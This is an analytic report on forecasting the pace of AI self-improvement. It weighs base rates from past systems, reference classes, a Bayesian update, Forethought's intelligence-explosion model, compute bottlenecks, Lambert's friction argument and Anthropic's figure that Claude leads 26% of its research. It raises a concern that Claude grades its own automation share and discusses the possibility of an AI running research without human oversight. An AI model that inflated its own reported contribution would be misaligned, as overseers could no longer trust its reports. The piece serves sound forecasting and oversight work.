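Assuming no change can fail badly across versions. Within about a year of o3's release, the longest time horizon that METR had measured rose about eightfold. The long-run trend implied a 3.6-fold rise, which was too low but much closer than assuming no change. A forecaster could not have foreseen this failure from the collections of training runs, because within each collection the algorithm stays fixed and only the data or training time increases.

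## Base rates for claims about the speed of self-improvement

Nobody has collected as many learning curves for self-improving AI as for ordinary training runs, so people judging claims about the speed of self-improvement tend to argue from the cases they remember. The table lists seven of these cases.

| Case | What people extrapolated | Did progress level off? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
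| AM and Eurisko, 1976–1983 | From arithmetic to higher mathematics, with a few more heuristics | Yes, after about 200 concepts, within hours | Eurisko did not get past the plateau in mathematics |
| Evolved creatures, from 1994 | From simple swimmers to complex bodies and behaviour, with faster computers | Yes, within a few hundred generations in single runs, and for about two decades across the field | A syllabus written by people doubled the number of behaviours, but bodies stayed simple |
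| Atari games, from 2013 | From the first games to general-purpose AI | Yes, near zero from the start in the hardest games | Novelty bonuses and archives of visited places had broken the plateau by 2020 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | From fast mastery of Go to fast progress in AI generally | Gains slowed within weeks but did not stop | Similar programs grew stronger with far more training |
| Dota 2, 2017–2019 | From one player to five | Yes, within ten months for the main network | A new network passed it after two months of training |
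| Agents on long tasks, 2024–2026 | From the agents' early lead, and from the trend in time horizons | Within hours for single models, but not across versions | Newer models went much further |
| Agents that improve code, 2025–2026 | From the first gains to continuing self-improvement | Usually, within a few rounds or about 50 experiments | Stronger models and a memory of past attempts raised the level |

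### Why the tally is not a frequency

How often early curves misled depends on what counts as misleading. Progress slowed at some point in all seven cases, but only two, AM and the evolved creatures, stayed largely stuck at the plateau despite years of further work. In Dota 2, the people who extrapolated from one player to five were broadly right.

These seven systems are not a random sample, because a program that improved for an afternoon and then stopped rarely becomes famous. A forecaster could learn little even from a random sample of seven. If two of the seven had stalled for years, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 4% to 71%.

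Hindsight also affects how we classify each case. The plateau of OpenAI's main Dota 2 network counts as broken only because OpenAI chose to train a second network. If OpenAI had stopped after beating the world champions, the same method would seem to have reached its limit.

The recent cases have had little time to show a lasting plateau, whereas AM has had fifty years. The seven outcomes are also not independent, because DeepMind ran both the Atari and the Go projects, and Claude models appear in both of the last two rows.

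### Reference classes that disagree

A forecaster can instead ask how one kind of system has usually fared, but the answer depends on which kind they choose as the reference class.

Single improvement loops rarely keep their early pace. In CoEvoBench, where language models improved a smaller agent, a later candidate brought a bigger gain than the first in 3 of 28 runs (11%).

Self-play in exact simulators also slows down, but often only after large gains. AlphaGo Zero's daily gains fell to about a tenth of their earlier size, yet self-play programs surpassed the best human players in backgammon, chess, shogi and Go. In this class, claims that the early pace will continue therefore have a low base rate, while claims that the system will become superhuman have a high one.

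**Industry-wide trends** have so far held or steepened. According to Cotra, the long-run trend in time horizons as of January 2026 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. METR's estimate had already reached at least 16 hours by May. But one trend is not enough to calculate a frequency.

Even within AI, the choice of field greatly changes the forecast. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gathers estimates of how quickly researchers reduced the resources needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance. The last column of the table converts each doubling time into a yearly rate.

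| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Improvement per year at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 | 25 days | About 25,000 times |
| Go | 4 months | 8 times |
| Translation | 4 to 6 months | 4 to 8 times |
| Language models | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Atari (data needed, not computing power) | 10 to 18 months | 1.6 to 2.3 times |
| Image recognition | 16 months | 1.7 times |

The estimates for Dota 2, Go and translation are rougher and cover shorter periods than the one for image recognition. The figure of 25,000 is so large because it comes from extending a brief burst of progress over a year.

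All these fields improved, but researchers have little reason to measure progress in a field that has stood still. Forethought also cites a study of algorithms over several decades, not only in AI. For large problems, close to half of the algorithm families basically did not improve in efficiency. About a quarter doubled their efficiency every one to three years, and about a quarter did so in less than a year.

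The right reference class depends largely on where the next improvement comes from. An agent that edits its own scaffold while its weights stay fixed resembles the other single loops. A company that uses AI in its research but also buys more chips, hires people and collects data is closer to the industry-wide trend. Claims about self-improvement often use evidence from the second kind of case to draw conclusions about the first.

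### A worked update

Suppose an AI system improves quickly for a year, and six months later its progress has not slowed. How much should those six months raise the probability that it will gain at least as much in the second year as in the first?

The calculation needs three assumptions:

- **Prior.** An observer who thinks of single loops starts at 10%, close to the 3 in 28 from CoEvoBench. One who thinks of the industry starts at 80%, which is a judgement and not a measured frequency. An observer who gives the two classes equal weight starts at 45%.
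- **Evidence if H is true.** A system that will keep its pace for the whole year shows no slowdown by the middle of it 90% of the time.
- **Evidence if H is false.** A system that will fall short still shows no slowdown by then 45% of the time.

The evidence is twice as likely if H is true (90/45), so it doubles the odds. Odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9, which is a probability of 18%. The last column shows a stricter test, which only 15% of the systems that fall short would pass.

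| Prior | After the ordinary test | After the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 45% | 62% | 83% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% |

The choice of reference class matters more here than the new evidence. After the ordinary test, the first observer still thinks H is unlikely and the last is nearly certain of it, even though they interpret the test the same way. For the first observer to reach 80% confidence in H, the evidence would have to be 36 times as likely if H is true as if it is false. Five independent tests of the ordinary kind would almost be enough, but five monthly readings of the same curve are not independent.

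The fast first year does not count as additional evidence in this calculation, because the CoEvoBench figure used as the prior already comes from runs that had improved.

### The growth-model alternative

Forethought's researchers model the feedback directly instead of choosing among past cases. They imagine that AI has taken over all research on AI software (algorithms, training data and scaffolds) while the amount of hardware stays fixed. Better software then provides more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

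Which effect wins depends on a number called r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency doubled every six months while cumulative effort doubled every year, r would be 2. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, derive how long each doubling of software takes compared with the one before:

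T₂ = T₁ · 2^(p(1/r − 1))

T₁ and T₂ are the lengths of two successive doublings. The number p is smaller when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, or when extra thinking helps less because experiments need computers. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling is quicker than the last. The next table uses p = 0.5 for illustration.

| r | Length of the eleventh doubling compared with the first |
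|---|---|
| 0.4 | 181 times as long |
| 1.0 | The same |
| 1.2 | 0.56 times as long |
| 3.6 | 0.08 times as long |

Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, a range in which small differences matter a lot, with a median of 1.2. They based this on how fast AI software has become more efficient and how fast the research effort behind it has grown. For language models, Forethought chose a doubling time of about six months, which lies between its estimates of eight months for training and under four months for the cost of running models. It used the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort. Davidson and Houlden then adjusted for limited computing power and for AI researchers becoming smarter.

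They put the probability that software progress would accelerate at about 60%. This figure follows almost directly from the range they chose, 0.4 to 3.6. They spread their probability evenly across it on a logarithmic scale, and about 58% of the range on that scale lies above 1. If both ends were a quarter lower, at 0.3 and 2.7, the probability would be about 45%.

How dramatic the result would be depends on two more factors. The first is how much research speeds up immediately when AI takes it over. Davidson and Houlden imagine AI replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. They expect this to make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The second is how much more efficient software could become before reaching a fundamental limit. They estimate between a million and 10 quadrillion times, and acknowledge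 a fair amount of guesswork about this limit.

| Progress at recent rates | Probability that it takes a year or less |
|---|---|
| 3 years or more | About 60% |
| 10 years or more | About 20% |

Their model assumes a fundamental limit on software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency lowers r by a fixed amount, so that r reaches zero at the limit. Progress accelerates only while r is above 1, so acceleration lasts for 1 − 1/r of the available doublings, where r is the starting value. At the median of 1.2, that is one sixth. If software could still improve ten-billion-fold, or about 33 doublings, acceleration would end after five or six of them. Progress would then slow down, though the initial speed-up could keep it very fast for a long time.

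The most explosive of these forecasts also contains an S-shaped curve. Its height depends on a limit that nobody can measure from the early part of the curve. Davidson and Houlden call the model "a back-of-the-envelope calculation" and say they put little faith in the specific numbers. They also leave out the possibility that today's methods stop yielding progress soon after AI takes over the research, or that superhuman AI finds radically new methods.

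### If experiments need more computers

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. A million brilliant automated researchers with no extra hardware might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Training each new generation of models could also take months, no matter how quickly its designers thought.

Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. A laboratory that halves the computing power an experiment needs can run twice as many experiments on the same machines. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of the model in which some of the software progress goes into shortening training runs, and reached the same broad conclusion.

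The reply works only if cognitive labour (L) can substitute well enough for computing power (C). Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution of 1. If labour and computing power are equally important, research input is then √(L · C). If computing power stays fixed, a hundred times as much labour gives ten times the input, and more labour can keep raising it without limit. With an elasticity of 0.5, the corresponding formula is 2 / (1/L + 1/C). If both start at 1, a hundred times as much labour gives only 1.98 times the input, and no amount of labour can more than double it.

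Past data do not show which of these formulas is right, because no laboratory has increased its number of researchers a hundredfold while keeping its computers the same. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite as sceptics, doubt that such an explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

A similar problem affects figures for AI-written code. In July, METR (2026) analysed what an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic implied for its researchers. AI might have made coding at least 23 times faster while other work held the researchers back. Or it might have made coding only moderately faster, with each extra piece of code quite valuable. Both explanations fit the eightfold rise, so code output alone cannot show how much faster the research is going.

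### Loss at each step, or compounding

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, agrees that AI is improving AI. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that a runaway loop requires models that can keep improving themselves, gains that grow with each round, and too little friction to cancel those gains. He expects friction to offset enough of the gains that progress looks closer to linear than exponential.

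Lambert's first source of friction is that agents do best when they can optimise a single number, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, whereas a leading model has to do well on many measures at once and the best researchers make many ideas work together. He says more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. People also had high hopes for automated tuning during his doctorate, but it never changed his job.

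The second is that many copies of similar models tend to produce similar ideas, while people can supervise only so many of them. Lambert points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k) times faster. Speeding up 90% of a researcher's work a hundredfold makes the whole about nine times faster, and speeding up that 90% further can never make the whole more than ten times faster.

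The last source of friction Lambert describes is organisational, and he considers it a smaller obstacle. People decide which projects get expensive computing time, and he does not expect a company to give billions of dollars' worth of it to an isolated AI.

These are reasons to expect smaller gains than a perfect loop would bring, but they do not determine how much smaller. Suppose the first round of a loop improves a system by 10 points and each later round brings 80% of the previous gain. The total gain can then be at most 50 points. If each round brings 100% of the previous gain, progress is linear, and if it brings 105%, progress accelerates. Lambert and his opponents agree that friction exists but disagree about whether each round, after friction, still brings a larger gain than the one before.

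The best public evidence for acceleration comes from METR's review of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR found that growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

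The confidence interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty about the size of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check much of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

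Doubling overall progress probably requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how large:

1. Capability grows through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.
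2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, researchers need a still larger speed-up to keep the new pace, perhaps 10 times.

Some Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Cotra's reasoning implies that if better models speed up researchers further, the gains could compound very quickly. A simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But a version of Lambert's argument about loss also applies to this extrapolation. An acceleration that needs ever more labour just to hold its pace can stall if AI stops supplying that labour.

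Experts disagree widely on the second step. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers about five times faster would double overall progress. The AI Futures Project's model implies that doubling progress would take a speedup of about eight times. Anthropic estimated at the time that it would take roughly ten times the gain it was observing, which would be about 40 times if that gain was fourfold. The same report of faster researchers therefore supports very different forecasts. METR (2026) had warned in May that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

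So far, forecasts of slow acceleration have done worse than Lambert's general argument might suggest. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, most of METR's evidence comes from well-specified tasks with clear answers, the kind on which Lambert expects AI to do well.

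A test of research judgement, one of the skills Lambert expected to hold AI back, gives more direct evidence on his case. Anthropic showed its models difficult points in real research sessions and asked them to choose the next step. According to gentic.news, the best model beat the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The comparison has only two data points, and choosing one step well is much easier than planning a year of research.

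### What Claude's 26% measures

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this figure as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its own successors.

The figure uses Epoch AI's proposed automation scale, which runs from level 0, where people work without AI, to level 5, where AI works with no human involvement. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, where Claude completes most of the task from a high-level instruction and a person supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories.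 Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models assigned the levels.

Claude therefore both does the work and grades it. Using separate graders guards against some mistakes, but models from one family may apply the same standard for what counts as leading. If many tasks fall just below the boundary, a slightly generous grader could add many points. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

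The scale also makes gradual improvement look like sudden jumps. If Claude's contribution to a task rises from 45% to 55%, the grader may move the whole task from "collaborates" to "leads". More than 90% of the work was already rated "collaborates" or higher in August, so the rise from under 1% to 26% may reflect a moderate improvement across many similar tasks. Similarly, the pass rate on a test can stay near zero and then rise quickly while the underlying scores improve gradually.

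The share can't exceed 100%, so it must eventually flatten even if AI research keeps accelerating. Scores on this kind of scale can approach the maximum quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from about 20% in 2024 on a benchmark for reproducing published research to near the maximum fifteen months later. The relevant figure for full self-improvement is the share at level 5, which was zero in August.

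Several curves pass through the two published points, taking the February figure as exactly 1%:

| Shape | February 2027 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Over 100%, which is impossible | Over 100%, which is impossible |
| Straight line | 51% | 76% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100% | 92% | Over 99% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 40% | 40% | 40% |

The exponential would already have passed 100% by November 2026. The last row assumes that most of the remaining work needs judgement that Claude lacks, and two data points are not enough to distinguish this case from the others. Benjamin Todd, a writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be nearly fully automated by the end of that year. A straight line gives about 68% and 93% for those dates, so Todd's forecast does not require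 an especially steep curve, but it does require the remaining tasks to be about as easy to hand over as the first 26%.

Even a correct forecast of the share of tasks that Claude leads would not be enough to predict the speed of AI progress. If those tasks had taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. If the 26% figure and METR's estimate of a doubling are both about right, much of the gain probably comes from the larger body of work on which Claude only collaborates. Even if Claude led every task, waiting for experiments to finish could still limit the speed of research.

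EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) discusses an unnamed Anthropic contact's forecast, passed on by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that AI would surpass human researchers within nine months. The contact gave no evidence for the date, and the index does not test the forecast because it measures who does the work, not who does it better.

Anthropic's choices also affect the curve. The company said it would expect these numbers to change if AI developers agreed to slow down. In the worked update, the rise to 26% would be weak evidence, because a company whose automation will soon stall on harder tasks could show the same rise as one heading for full automation. The measured pace of model improvement is stronger evidence because it reflects what the research produces.

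Anthropic has since published a measure that needs no grader. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how the company's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, has fallen over time. But this loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming.

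A new reading of the automation index in February 2027 could rule out some of the shapes in the table. A share above 60% would contradict a ceiling of 40%, while a share near 40% would count against both the straight line and the faster logistic curve. Showing that self-improvement is compounding would also require the pace of model improvement to keep rising by more than extra chips and staff can explain.
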